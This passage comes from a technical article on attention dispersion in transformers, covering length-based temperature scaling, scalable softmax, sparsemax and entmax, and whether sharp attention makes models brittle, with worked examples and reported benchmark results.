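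For example, an entropy of 2 nats gives a temperature of 0.48. Veličković and colleagues found the formula by collecting inputs where the largest item did not have the highest logit, working out which temperature would give that item the most weight, and fitting a curve to the results.

The correction recovers only 3.9 of the 44.8 percentage points lost as the number of items grows from 16 to 1,024. The formula may be partly responsible. With the published coefficients, it stops giving usable temperatures below 1 once entropy reaches about 6 nats, or 400 effective tokens, so it can't sharpen the most diffuse heads.

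The same formula did not work when Veličković and colleagues simply added it to Gemma 2B for CLRS-Text, a benchmark of thirty classical algorithms written as text. The benchmark's inputs include decimal numbers that take up several tokens each, so a head may need to attend to all the tokens of a number. The formula was designed to pick out one item, so it pushes the head towards a single token. To fit a new formula, they would have had to find out which of Gemma's many heads mattered for each task and how sharp each should be, which they describe as a research project in its own right.

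They instead used the original formula in every head during both fine-tuning and testing, so the model could learn queries and keys suited to the formula. This version beat ordinary fine-tuning on nearly all thirty algorithms. Some of the exceptions, including heapsort and bubble sort, have inputs that fill much of the context window and are longer than those used to fit the formula.

### Scaling logits with the length of the text

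If the other n − 1 tokens all have equal logits, a token's logit must be ln(n − 1) higher than theirs for it to get half the attention weight. That gap is 8.3 for 4,000 tokens and 11.8 for 128,000. It grows only with the logarithm of the context length, which suggests multiplying the logits by log n.

*Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022) tested this in machine translation. Scaling significantly improved translations of sentences longer than 20 tokens when the model had trained only on shorter ones, but it had no significant effect when the training and test sentences had the same range of lengths.

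Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, first let a model learn the scaling for itself. The model had 162 million parameters and a separate adjustable factor for every context length up to 1,024. After training, the factors closely followed a logarithmic curve. Nakanishi then built the logarithm into the function:

aⱼ = exp(s · ln n · eⱼ) / (exp(s · ln n · e₁) + … + exp(s · ln n · eₙ))

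The formula is ordinary softmax with a temperature of 1 / (s ln n), where n is the context length and each head learns its own s. The temperature falls as the context grows. The upper limit on any attention weight becomes n^(sδ − 1), where δ is the spread of the attention scores, so a weight no longer has to shrink as the context grows if δ is greater than 1/s.

Scalable softmax doesn't make every head sharp. If the highest logit exceeds the next highest by more than 1/s, the top token's weight approaches 1 as the text grows. If all the logits are within less than 1/s of each other, the weights still flatten. Suppose one token has a logit of 3 and all the others have −2. In a text of 1,000 tokens, ordinary softmax gives the top token a weight of 0.13, while scalable softmax with s = 0.43 gives it more than 0.999. At 100,000 tokens, the top token's weight falls to 0.0015 with ordinary softmax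 and moves even closer to 1 with scalable softmax.

Nakanishi trained full models on texts of 1,024 tokens and tested them with a "needle" task, which requires recalling a seven-digit number hidden in a long text. The scalable-softmax model retrieved the number fairly reliably at about ten times the training length. The ordinary model succeeded only at short lengths, and in texts of 8,000 tokens even its best head put almost no weight on the number. The comparison probably overstates the effect of dispersion, because Nakanishi also changed the models' position encoding for the long texts without retraining them, and this change alone made the ordinary model worse at short lengths.

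Later studies support scaling with length but use different formulas. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) found that multiplying all logits by 1.5 helped a model on long needle-in-a-haystack tests, but a factor that grew logarithmically with position helped more. *Scale-invariant Attention* (2025) uses roughly the square root of the logarithm of distance and reports that models generalise to at least 16 times their training length without further training.

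Theorists have proposed multiplying the logits by factors that grow with context length n, from the square root of log n up to the square of log n. Hayase and Karakida (2026) show in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* that these proposals differ because they assume different numbers of tokens with logits close to the maximum. If the factor is too small, the head can't separate the leading tokens, and if it is too large, the head's entropy collapses. When the logits behave like independent draws from a normal distribution, the highest one rises as the text grows, so a factor of about the square root of log n is enough. A larger factor is needed when the text contains many near-matches.

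Different heads may also need different scaling. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) lets each head learn its own power of log n, combined with entmax. On a sequence-copying task, all the heads learned negative powers, which made their attention more diffuse as the text grew.

Some large models already adjust temperature for long contexts. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists temperature scaling among the methods behind Llama 4 Scout's context window of 10 million tokens. It also lists Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5-1M and Qwen3 as using YaRN, a method for extending a model's context that includes a temperature change. *TabICLv2* (2026), which presents a model for data tables, describes YaRN's temperature scaling as fixed, so it differs from a factor that each head learns. According to the same paper, temperature scaling is also more practical than replacing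 softmax, because the replacements need special implementations that don't work with FlashAttention, a widely used method for computing attention quickly.

Researchers are also applying the idea to speculative decoding, which speeds up text generation by having a small model draft text for a larger one to check. The larger model tends to accept less of the draft as the text gets longer. *SharpDraft* (2026) scales the small model's queries according to how many tokens it attends to, with the aim of keeping the share of attention weight on the top few tokens steady.

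### Changing the temperature of a trained model

Lowering a trained model's temperature is a simple way to try to counter any harm from dispersion. The evidence that it works is mixed, partly because the experiments change different things.

The most controlled comparison is by Zhu, Hu and Kozlowski (2026), in *Approximating Softmax in Pretrained LLMs*. They tested ten models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, flattening and, separately, sharpening the attention in every head without retraining. For each model, they chose the two temperatures so that both changed the attention weights by the same average amount. They then measured how well the model predicted Wikipedia text in blocks of 2,048 tokens.

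With small changes, flattening did more damage than sharpening in seven models and less in two, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-72B. The result for Llama-3.1-70B was inconclusive. With changes ten times as large, flattening did more damage in eight models, and the results for the other two were inconclusive. Model size didn't explain the differences. Slight sharpening therefore seems to harm a typical model less than slight flattening, but this doesn't show that sharpening improves it.

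Zhu and colleagues also tested how many tokens one of the models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, needs. Keeping only the top half of tokens by logit in each row raised perplexity by 0.13 percent, and keeping the top quarter raised it by 0.83 percent. Keeping about 1 percent, at most around 20 tokens per row, raised it by 90 percent. Much of the long tail can be removed with little effect, but the model depends on far more than a few top tokens.

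Gao, Chen and Huang tested sharpening on a task where it should have helped (*The First Drop of Ink*, 2026). Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to answer a question from one relevant passage among many distractors. Some distractors were repeated filler sentences, while "hard" distractors were about the right topic but didn't contain the answer. In the heads that retrieve information from the context, which make up about 1 to 2 percent of all heads, the relevant passage's average logit was about 7 to 10 higher than the filler's but only 2 to 3 higher than the hard distractors'.

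A lower temperature widens both gaps, so it should shift attention to the relevant passage. But at a temperature of 0.9, accuracy fell at every proportion of hard distractors. Gao and colleagues argue that this happened because the model learned its weights at a temperature of 1, and changing the temperature disrupts computations that depend on those weights.

The possible benefit was also small. A temperature of 0.9 widens a gap of 2.5 to 2.8, which raises the ratio between two weights from 12 to 16. The same change can have large side effects in other heads. If a head puts 0.9 of its weight on a sink and spreads the rest evenly over 100 tokens, a temperature of 0.9 raises the sink's weight to 0.95, which halves the head's output. Gao and colleagues didn't test whether this effect caused the loss of accuracy, but it shows how sharpening can weaken useful heads.

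*Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (Demir and Doğan, 2025) reports that changing temperature can help a trained model, but often by making attention flatter. Demir and Doğan studied models that learn a task from examples in the prompt when those examples differ from the training data. For a simplified transformer doing linear regression, they derived the best temperature exactly. With many examples, it is approximately the variance of the test inputs divided by the variance of the training inputs. If the variance doubles, the logits grow in proportion, and doubling the temperature restores their usual scale.

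Their formula also gives a higher temperature when the example labels are noisier, since averaging over more examples cancels more of the errors. This effect fades as the number of examples grows. Demir and Doğan then tested Llama2-7B on science questions, with wrong but plausible labels on some examples. Adjusting the temperature improved its answers, and the best temperature rose with the share of wrong labels.

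These results are compatible. Gao and colleagues sharpened attention in a model operating within its intended context length of 128,000 tokens. Demir and Doğan chose a temperature to suit a specific mismatch between training and test data, and label noise required flatter attention.

Sharpening did help in one of Nakanishi's experiments. Replacing softmax with scalable softmax after training substantially improved needle retrieval, although the model was still much worse than one trained with scalable softmax from the start. Nakanishi set s to 0.168, which gives a temperature of about 0.66 at 8,000 tokens, nearly eight times the training length. At 100 tokens the temperature is 1.3, which flattens the weights, and the model did get worse on short texts. Sharpening seems most useful beyond the lengths a model trained on, where dispersion has made its heads flatter than they were in training.

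Giving more weight to the right tokens may not improve the answer. *Beyond Multiplicity Correction* (Park, 2026) tested this in the last layer of DistilBERT, a small language model, using prompts that asked it to recall one of eight colours. The paper compared two ways of stopping groups of similar tokens from taking too much weight. One divided each token's weight by the size of its group, and the other averaged the group's logits and values before applying softmax.

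Averaging increased the attention weight on the relevant token by 0.0003 when the prompt repeated irrelevant facts, but the probability of the right answer fell by 0.002. This is weak evidence about attention in general, because the model's accuracy was 13.1 percent, barely above the 12.5 percent expected from guessing, and averaging changed the values as well as the weights. It does show that an increase in attention weight isn't enough to show that the output improved.

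More selective methods may avoid some of these problems. *DySCO* (2026) uses retrieval heads to identify relevant tokens during generation and increases attention to those tokens only, instead of rescaling every logit. Another option is to train with a lower temperature from the start, as in *Learning to Focus* (2025), which reports significant gains on long-context tasks. Like adaptive temperature in Gemma, this lets the rest of the model adjust.

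### Heads on short and long prompts

Researchers usually identify heads on short prompts, where dispersion has little effect. Veličković and colleagues point out that the heads in published circuits look sharp on inputs like those the model trained on. But when they asked Gemma 2B for the largest number in a list, the entropy of the attention heads in its first layer rose as the list got longer.

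Name-mover heads in GPT-2 give the right name an average weight of 0.58 in prompts of roughly 15 tokens, but that weight could fall sharply in a longer text. If the other 14 tokens share the remaining 0.42 equally, and the text grows to 1,000 tokens with the new tokens having the same logits as those 14, the name's weight would fall to 0.02. If the first token instead holds 0.40 of the remaining weight, the other 13 tokens and new ones like them would have much lower logits, and the name would keep a weight of 0.23. In both cases, the head would no longer give most of its weight to the name. The short prompts alone don't determine which case is closer to the truth.

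The content of the added text matters as well as its length. We can estimate the effect from the midpoints of the ranges that Gao and colleagues measured, treating all tokens in a passage alike. In a context of 128,000 tokens of filler, a retrieval head would put about 83 percent of its weight on a relevant passage of 125 tokens. If a tenth of the filler became hard distractors, that share would drop to about 10 percent. The model's accuracy followed a similar pattern, falling steeply as distractors replaced the first tenth of the filler and much more slowly after that.

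Length still affected accuracy independently. When Gao and colleagues cut the context from 131,000 to 47,000 tokens, accuracy improved by nearly the same amount whether they removed mostly hard distractors or random passages. This is consistent with dispersion, although a shorter text could also be easier for other reasons.

An explanation of a head should therefore state the prompt length and kind of text it is based on. Logit gaps are useful alongside attention weights, because adding unrelated tokens doesn't directly change the gap between the logits of two existing tokens. Gao and colleagues used logits to find retrieval heads because, at 128,000 tokens, the attention weights were too small to compute with reliably. The resulting head scores were very consistent across different sets of examples.

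In a model with scalable softmax, a head whose top logit exceeds the others by more than 1/s instead gets sharper as the text grows. It may therefore look diffuse on a short prompt and select a single token on a long one.

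## Sparsemax and entmax: attention with exact zeros

Sparsemax and entmax can avoid dispersion because, unlike softmax, they can give a token a weight of exactly zero.

### Sparsemax

Attention weights are nonnegative and sum to one. The set of all weights that meet these conditions is called the probability simplex. For three tokens it is a triangle, and each corner puts all the weight on one token. The three logits are a point in the same space, usually outside the triangle. *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (Martins and Astudillo, 2016) defines sparsemax as the point of the simplex closest to the logits. This point often lies on an edge or a corner, where at least one weight is zero.

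Finding the closest point takes four steps:

1. Sort the logits from highest to lowest.
2. Find the size of the support, which is the largest k for which 1 + k × (the kth logit) is greater than the sum of the top k logits.
3. Compute the threshold τ = (sum of the top k logits − 1) / k.
4. Subtract τ from every logit and replace negative results with zero.

The logits in the earlier example are 2.0, 1.8, 1.6, 1.4 and 1.2. For k = 3, the test in step 2 compares 1 + 3 × 1.6 = 5.8 with 5.4, so the third token stays in. For k = 4, it compares 6.6 with 6.8, so the fourth token drops out. The support has three tokens, the threshold is (5.4 − 1) / 3 = 1.467, and the weights are 0.533, 0.333, 0.133, 0 and 0.

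Among tokens with nonzero weight, the difference between two sparsemax weights equals the difference between their logits. A token therefore gets all the weight once its logit is at least 1 higher than the next highest. Dividing the example's logits by a temperature of 0.2 makes this gap exactly 1, so sparsemax puts all the weight on the first token, while softmax at the same temperature gives it 0.64. Sparsegen, a related function, chooses the weights that minimise their squared distance to the logits minus λ times the sum of their squares. For λ below 1, this is equivalent to sparsemax with a temperature of 1 − λ.

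Martins and Astudillo first tried sparsemax attention in a recurrent network, an older design that reads text one word at a time. The network had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It was right 82.2 percent of the time with sparsemax, 82.1 percent with softmax and 81.0 percent with no attention. In *The Explanation Game*, Treviso and Martins (2020) likewise found accuracies within 0.3 percentage points of softmax on four text-classification datasets. Exact zeros barely reduced accuracy in these small models, but each model had only one attention mechanism.

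### Entmax

Entmax covers the range between softmax and sparsemax, and beyond. Its weights are

aⱼ = max((α − 1)eⱼ − τ, 0)^(1/(α − 1))

where eⱼ is the logit of token j and τ is the threshold that makes the weights sum to one. At α = 2 the exponent is 1 and the formula is sparsemax. As α falls towards 1, the weights approach those of softmax.

The formula is the solution to a trade-off. Entmax chooses the weights that maximise

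a₁e₁ + … + aₙeₙ + H(a), with H(a) = [(a₁ − a₁^α) + … + (aₙ − aₙ^α)] / (α(α − 1))

The first term is larger when the weight is on tokens with high logits, and H, a generalised entropy, is larger when the weight is spread out. As α approaches 1, H approaches Shannon entropy.

| Function | Weights for the five logits | Support | Effective tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax (α = 1) | 0.29, 0.23, 0.19, 0.16, 0.13 | 5 | 4.8 |
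| Entmax, α = 1.5 | 0.39, 0.27, 0.18, 0.11, 0.05 | 5 | 4.1 |
| Sparsemax (α = 2) | 0.53, 0.33, 0.13, 0, 0 | 3 | 2.6 |

Entmax with α = 1.5, the most common choice, gives no zeros here because the logits are too close together. The fifth token gets zero weight once the temperature is below about 0.55. A token always gets zero weight if its logit is at least 1/(α − 1) below the highest logit. This gap is 2 for α = 1.5 and 1 for sparsemax. A token can also get zero weight with a smaller gap, as the fourth token does under sparsemax.

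Neither function lets a head switch itself off, because the weights still sum to one.

### Tokens without a gradient

Training changes a head's queries and keys according to gradients, which measure how the weights respond to small changes in the logits. For sparsemax, the gradients follow from the threshold. A token in the support has the weight eⱼ − τ, and τ is (the sum of the logits in the support − 1) / s, where s is the number of tokens in the support. Raising a logit inside the support by a small amount raises τ by 1/s of that amount. Raising one outside it leaves τ alone. The derivative of token i's weight with respect to token j's logit is therefore

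- 1 − 1/s if i and j are the same token, inside the support
- −1/s if they are different tokens, both inside the support
- 0 if either token is outside it

In the example, raising the top logit by 0.03 adds 0.02 to its weight and subtracts 0.01 from each of the next two. Raising the fourth logit from 1.4 to 1.45 changes no weights, because it is still below the threshold of 1.467.

If a head gives zero weight to the one token that would have helped, that text provides no direct gradient to raise the token's logit, whereas softmax would provide a small one. The head can still recover because all tokens share the same query and key matrices, so updates from other tokens may lift the missing one over the threshold. But if the support shrinks to a single token (s = 1), 1 − 1/s is zero, and that row of weights provides no gradient to the head's queries and keys.

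Under entmax with α = 1.5, a token's gradient is roughly proportional to the square root of its weight, so a token with a weight of 0.0001 gets about a hundred times the gradient it would get under softmax. The gradient fades smoothly to zero as the token leaves the support, rather than stopping abruptly as it does under sparsemax.

Making α too large can reduce accuracy. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* repeats Veličković and colleagues' task of finding the largest item in a set. On sets of 4,096 items, accuracy was 36.8 percent with α = 1.5, 53.4 percent with α = 16 and 28.1 percent with α = 64. The paper attributes the drop at large α to the weights collapsing onto one token and the gradient disappearing.

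### Heads that learn their own alpha

In *Adaptively Sparse Transformers*, Correia, Niculae and Martins (2019) brought entmax into the transformer and let each head learn its own α between 1 and 2. To make α learnable, they derived a formula for how the attention weights change with it. They trained 144-head translation models with an encoder, which reads the source sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation.

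Replacing softmax with entmax barely changed translation quality. On the largest dataset, English to German, entmax with learned α scored 26.93 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. Softmax scored 26.02, and entmax with α fixed at 1.5 scored 25.89. On three other language pairs, both entmax versions beat softmax by at most 0.6 points. Training ran at 75 percent of softmax's speed with learned α and 90 percent with fixed α.

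Many heads remained dense, although training could have made all of them sparse. Most of the heads whose training Correia and colleagues plotted moved towards softmax at first, and some turned back after about a thousand steps. One fell to α = 1.3 before ending near 2. In the encoder, the final values formed two groups, one near 2 and the other between 1 and 1.5. Correia and colleagues suggested that entirely sparse transformers may not be the best design.

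Some of the heads had recognisable jobs:

- Four heads attended to the previous token, with a median weight of 95.9 percent. The softmax model had three such heads, with a median of 93.5 percent.
- A head with α = 1.91 joined up words that the tokeniser had split, by spreading its weight over two or three pieces of the same word. On a measure of this behaviour the two best heads scored 88.5 and 89.8 percent, and no softmax head scored above 80.
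- A head with α = 1.05 attended to the question mark whenever the current token was a question word, with an average weight of 99.5 percent. The matching softmax head gave it 98.5 percent.

The question-mark head is almost a softmax head but is extremely sharp, because a large enough gap between logits gives sharp weights under any α. A head's α is therefore a poor measure of its sharpness. The comparison also shows that the zeros added little for heads that were already easy to read. The word-joining head is better evidence that sparsity helps, because the softmax model had no equally clear version of it.

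Correia and colleagues argued that exact zeros make specialised heads easier to find. They supported this with attention maps and averages like those above, but did not disable heads to see what each one contributed. They acknowledged that their work concerned the behaviour of heads and did not try to explain individual predictions.

### A failure in summarisation

*Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization* (Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues, 2019) reports a less favourable result for sparsemax in a transformer that summarises news articles. Sparsemax worked well in the encoder, where the heads set 97 percent of their weights to zero. The model's ROUGE-1 score, which measures word overlap with a human summary, was 38.73, compared with 38.76 for softmax.

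Performance fell sharply when sparsemax was extended to the decoder's top layer. The failure was traced to a single head in that layer, the copy head, which is trained to copy words from the article into the summary. Using sparsemax in this head roughly halved the ROUGE score. With softmax in the copy head and sparsemax everywhere else, the score was 38.30.

Baan and colleagues suspected that the zeros interfered with the training loss or with the copying of words outside the model's vocabulary, but did not test either idea. Both are plausible, because the usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct word, which is infinite if that probability is zero, and a word outside the vocabulary can only get probability through copying. Martins and Astudillo had already pointed out the problem of infinite loss for output probabilities and designed a separate loss to avoid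 it. An ordinary head only mixes value vectors, so the collapse is probably weak evidence about sparsemax in such heads.

The results for interpretability were mixed. With sparsemax, heads concentrated more on particular parts of speech and on names. Disabling any one of nine heads made a statistically significant difference to the summaries, whereas in the softmax model only the copy head had such an effect. But Baan and colleagues could prune 43 of the sparsemax model's 64 heads with little loss, compared with 34 in the softmax model, even though they used a weaker pruning penalty. Pruning removed most of the heads that specialised in parts of speech or names, and the strongest such head left in the encoder attended almost exclusively to the word "the".

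They took this as a reason to doubt that enforced sparsity makes a model more transparent. It does show that a head can look specialised and still be dispensable. But a model that needs 21 of these heads leaves less to explain than one that needs 30, provided the unneeded heads are pruned first.

### Resisting dispersion

Later interest in entmax has come mainly from work on long texts. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* proves that entmax can avoid dispersion. If a new token's logit is too low to pass the threshold, the token gets zero weight. The other weights still sum to one, so neither they nor the threshold change.

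The proof also gives the gap in logits that a head needs to put all its weight on the top tokens. Suppose k tokens share the highest logit and all the others share a lower one. If the gap is at least k^(1 − α) / (α − 1), each of the k tokens gets a weight of 1/k, however long the text. For a single top token and α = 1.5, that gap is 2. Softmax needs a gap of 8.3 to give one token even half the weight among 4,000. With α = 1.5 and a gap of only 1, the top token's weight still never falls below 0.25.

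This proof shows what entmax can do, but entmax doesn't always do it. Entropy can't exceed the logarithm of the support size, but the support may grow with the text. If all the logits are equal, entmax spreads its weight evenly, just as softmax does.

The same cut-off can remove relevant tokens. Suppose a head has to average 40 tokens with a logit of 3, and a longer text also includes one irrelevant token with a logit of 5. Under entmax with α = 1.5, the gap of 2 is just enough to give all 40 tokens zero weight. Under softmax, the 40 tokens would together keep 84 percent of the weight. This problem becomes more likely as texts grow, because the highest of a set of random logits tends to rise with the size of the set.

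This weakness shows up in copying a sequence. When models trained on sequences of up to 64 tokens were tested on sequences of 512, those with softmax copied 98.8 percent perfectly, while those with entmax at a fixed α of 1.5 copied only 14.6 percent. These models used ALiBi, which encodes position by lowering a token's logit in proportion to its distance from the query. The paper's main comparison uses a different position encoding and gives a similar result, but it lists the same series of entmax scores for both copying and reversing a sequence, at different lengths, so one of the two may be a transcription error.

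### Adaptive-scalable entmax

To fix the problem, the paper multiplies the logits by a factor that depends on the number of tokens n:

weights = entmax((δ + β(log n)^γ) × logits)

Each head computes β and γ from the current token's vector. A positive γ sharpens attention as the text gets longer, and a negative γ flattens it. If the logits behave like independent draws from a normal distribution, γ = −0.5 with δ = 0 cancels the growth in their spread.

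In a test of associative recall, the model sees many pairs of keys and values, each two tokens long, followed by four keys, and must reproduce all four values exactly. Training used sequences of at most 64 tokens, on which every method in the table scored about 100 percent.

| Function | 4,096 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 65,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 97.8% | 80.2% | 3.0% |
| Softmax with the same adaptive scaling | 98.7% | 85.2% | 21.7% |
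| Scalable softmax | 98.3% | 90.6% | 26.7% |
| Entmax, α = 1.5 | 92.7% | 66.8% | 9.3% |
| Adaptive-scalable entmax | 99.6% | 99.0% | 95.3% |

Combining exact zeros with adaptive scaling reaches 95.3 percent accuracy at about a thousand times the training length. Neither is enough alone, since plain entmax does worse than softmax at 16,000 tokens and adaptive scaling without zeros fails at 65,000.

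It also depends on how the model encodes position. All the models in the table use NAPE, in which half the heads have ALiBi and the other half have no position information. Under entmax, ALiBi's distance penalty eventually pushes every far-away token below the threshold, so the ALiBi heads attend within a hard window, while the other heads can search the whole text. RoPE, the usual method in current language models, rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. With RoPE, adaptive-scalable entmax scored 66.9 percent at 128 tokens and 0.8 percent at 256, while softmax scored 3.1 percent and zero.

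Each figure is a best case, taken from the best of several training runs, with checkpoints chosen by accuracy, usually at eight times the training length. The models have between 2 and 10 million parameters. Adaptive-scalable entmax also doesn't score highest on every task. On copying at 4,096 tokens, it scored 86.6 percent, compared with 95.8 percent for scalable softmax.

### Language models with entmax

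The same paper trained language models with 420 million parameters on texts of 2,048 tokens. On short texts, all the methods performed about equally. At 16,000 tokens, adaptive-scalable entmax found a hidden "needle" in 97.4 percent of simple tests, compared with 75.2 percent for scalable softmax, 1.2 percent for plain entmax and 0.8 percent for softmax. On a harder version at 8,000 tokens, it still scored highest, but with only 25.4 percent. The paper used a smaller model, with 120 million parameters, only to check the scaling formula, which fitted the model's learned factors rather loosely.

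The results again depend on position encoding. When the models used RoPE with an adjustment for long texts, plain entmax found the simple needle every time at 16,000 tokens and scored 32.4 percent on the harder test, compared with 7.2 percent for the adaptive version. However, the adjustment made the models perform worse on short texts.

*AdaSplash-2* (Gonçalves, Pitorro and colleagues, 2026) reports on what appear to be the largest entmax language models with published results. They have up to 1 billion parameters, use a fixed α of 1.5 and were trained on 50 billion tokens, a tiny scale by commercial standards. The scores below are averages over several tasks.

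| Model | Short-text tasks | Long-context benchmark, 32,000 tokens | Learning from examples, 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, RoPE | 52.5 | 27.3 | 38.2 |
| Entmax, RoPE | 51.2 | 23.4 | 39.3 |
| Softmax, NAPE | 53.0 | 36.8 | 46.1 |
| Entmax, NAPE | 53.1 | 39.4 | 62.2 |

On the long-context benchmark, most of the gain over ordinary softmax comes from NAPE, and entmax with RoPE does worse than softmax. The clearest evidence that entmax itself helps is on learning from examples in the prompt, where it scores 16 points higher than softmax when both use NAPE.

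With NAPE at 32,000 tokens, entmax did best on tasks where the answer depended on many parts of the text. It scored 45.8 on finding the most frequent words, where softmax scored 3.3. Exact zeros did not always help the model pick out a single item. On one of the single-needle tests, entmax scored 76.0 and softmax 98.0.

Speed used to be a strong argument against entmax. A program can compute softmax's denominator in one pass over the tokens, but finding the entmax threshold takes repeated passes. *AdaSplash* (2025) introduced GPU code that often matched the efficiency of FlashAttention-2. The newer version by Gonçalves and colleagues counts how many logits fall into each of eight ranges, uses the counts to estimate the threshold, then usually needs only one or two corrections. It also skips any 64-by-64 block of weights that are all zero. A training step is at least as fast as with FlashAttention-2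 once more than about 60 percent of the blocks are all zero, and over twice as fast when nearly all are. Gonçalves and colleagues ran these tests on an older type of GPU and have not yet built an optimised version for running a trained model.

No one appears to have tested whether entmax makes language models of this size easier to interpret, for example by tracing circuits or patching the tokens in a head's support. The existing measurements are somewhat encouraging. In an eight-layer model trained to copy sequences, *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* found that first-layer heads kept fewer than five tokens on average. But even if every layer kept only five, information could reach a given position by up to 5⁸ (about 390,000) routes.

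## Whether sharp attention is more brittle

Sharp attention could make a model brittle in three ways. Training could become unstable, a small change to the input could change the output, or a small change to the input could change the explanation of the output without changing the output itself. All three depend partly on how much a head's attention weights change when its logits change slightly.

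### How far the weights move

Differentiating the softmax formula at temperature t gives

- aᵢ(1 − aᵢ) / t for the effect of token i's logit on its own weight
- −aᵢaⱼ / t for the effect of token j's logit on token i's weight

The matrix of all these effects is the Jacobian, J = (diag(a) − aaᵀ) / t, where diag(a) has the weights on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its norm is the largest factor by which it can magnify a small change in the logits.

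When a head puts weights of 0.99 and 0.01 on two tokens, its softmax Jacobian has a norm of about 0.02/t, so the weights barely react to small changes in the scores. If the two tokens tie at 0.5 each, the norm is 1/(2t), the highest value softmax can reach. This is the maximum because the absolute values in row i of the Jacobian add up to 2aᵢ(1 − aᵢ)/t, which is never more than 1/(2t), and the norm of a symmetric matrix can't exceed its largest such row sum.

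Lowering the temperature therefore makes attention more sensitive at near-ties, but it also makes near-ties rarer. Suppose a small edit to the text moves the gap between two tokens' logits from −0.1 to 0.1. At temperature 1, the first token's weight rises from 0.475 to 0.525. At 0.1 it rises from 0.27 to 0.73, and at 0.01 from almost 0 to almost 1. But at temperature t, the leading token has less than 0.9 of the weight only when the gap is smaller than 2.2t. If gaps vary smoothly around zero from one text to another, a tenfold cut in temperature makes near-ties about ten times rarer and attention at them ten times as sensitive. At low temperature, most edits therefore hardly change the head's attention, while a few switch it abruptly from one token to another.

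Suppose a text mentions both "Mrs Okafor" and "Mrs Lindgren". If a very sharp induction head gives the two names nearly equal attention scores, moving a comma could switch which name it copies. The switch changes the head's output only if the two tokens have different value vectors.

The table compares how sensitive three functions are at temperature 1 when they give the same weights. The third column sums the magnification over all independent directions, instead of taking only the largest.

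| Attention weights | Softmax, largest | Softmax, total | Entmax (α = 1.5), largest | Sparsemax, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 1 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 0.02 on each of 50 tokens | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.14 | 1 |

The Jacobian of sparsemax has norm 1 when two or more tokens receive weight, and 0 when only one does. Sparsemax is therefore twice as sensitive as softmax at a two-way tie, and fifty times as sensitive when fifty tokens share the weight equally. But small changes to the scores of tokens below its threshold have no effect on its output. Its weights also change without sudden jumps. With two tokens, the weight on the first rises linearly from 0 to 1 as its score minus the second's goes from −1 to 1.

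*Energy-Entropy Regularization* (2026) studies looped transformers, which apply the same layer repeatedly, and concludes that low-entropy attention is more sensitive to input changes. This seems to contradict the softmax result, but the paper's argument uses an upper bound on sensitivity, which can be large where the true sensitivity is small. The Jacobian shows that the true sensitivity is small for a head with nearly all its weight on one token. Ties could still be a serious problem in a looped model, because any magnification above 1 compounds with each pass.

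### Predicting wrong answers from diffuse heads

The total in the third column is the trace of the Jacobian. At temperature 1 it equals 1 minus the sum of the squared weights, which is the same as 1 minus the reciprocal of the participation ratio. It is near 0 for a head that attends to one token and near 1 for a very diffuse head.

In *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026) use the trace to predict whether a model's answer is right. They reason that a correct answer depends on associations that training has reinforced, so further training would barely change the attention patterns behind it. A high trace would therefore suggest that the answer may be wrong.

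They checked the first part of this argument on five training checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, using 1,000 trivia questions. Between checkpoints, they selected the 10 percent of questions where the probability of the right answer had risen most. For those questions, the trace fell relative to the middle 80 percent. There was no such difference for the questions where the model had got worse. The effect was consistent but tiny, at 0.0035 on a scale from 0 to 1.

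To score an answer, Ostmeier and colleagues average the trace over tokens and then over all heads. The method needs no training and adds less than 1 percent overhead to running the model. They measure success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. Across five models and five datasets, their method averaged 0.736. An earlier attention-based score averaged 0.685, and the models' stated confidence averaged 0.655.

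The scores behind this average varied widely by task and model. The method scored 0.879 on mathematics problems but only 0.632 on checking factual claims. It scored between 0.80 and 0.82 on three Qwen3 models but 0.536 on Llama-3.1-8B, which is barely better than guessing. The entropy of the output tokens did much better on that model, scoring 0.723. Training a classifier on the separate values for each head raised the average to 0.867 when the test questions came from the same dataset as the training questions, but gave no benefit on a different dataset.

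These results count against the idea that sharp heads are generally fragile, since diffuse attention went with more wrong answers. But the trace and the norm measure different things. A head that spreads its weight evenly over fifty tokens has almost the highest possible trace because its weights can shift in 49 independent directions, but no single small change moves them far. A head split evenly between two tokens has a lower trace, but is much easier to flip from one token to the other.

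The trace also makes a head that attends to an attention sink look as stable as one that attends to the right token. Length may explain part of the result, because harder questions tend to produce longer reasoning, and longer texts give heads more tokens to spread their weight over. Ostmeier and colleagues acknowledge that the trace measures how easily the weights would move, not the size of the gradient that reaches the head.

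### Entropy collapse during training

Sharp attention has been linked to unstable training. In *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023) tracked attention entropy in models for images, speech, translation and text. Low entropy repeatedly coincided with a loss that oscillated or diverged. When they doubled the usual learning rate of an image model, entropy fell to nearly zero in all its layers and training failed. They called this entropy collapse.

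They also proved how low the entropy can go. Let σ be the largest singular value of the combined query-key matrix, multiplied by that of XXᵀ, where X contains the input vectors. For n tokens, the entropy of every row is at least

ln(1 + (n − 1)β) + σ√(n(n − 1)) β / (1 + (n − 1)β), with β = exp(−σ√(n/(n − 1)))

For 197 tokens, this minimum is 3.67 nats when σ is 5, 0.09 when σ is 10 and about 0.00001 when σ is 20. Moderate growth in the weights is therefore enough to let the entropy fall almost to zero. Some inputs and weights reach the minimum, but a large σ doesn't force the entropy down to it.

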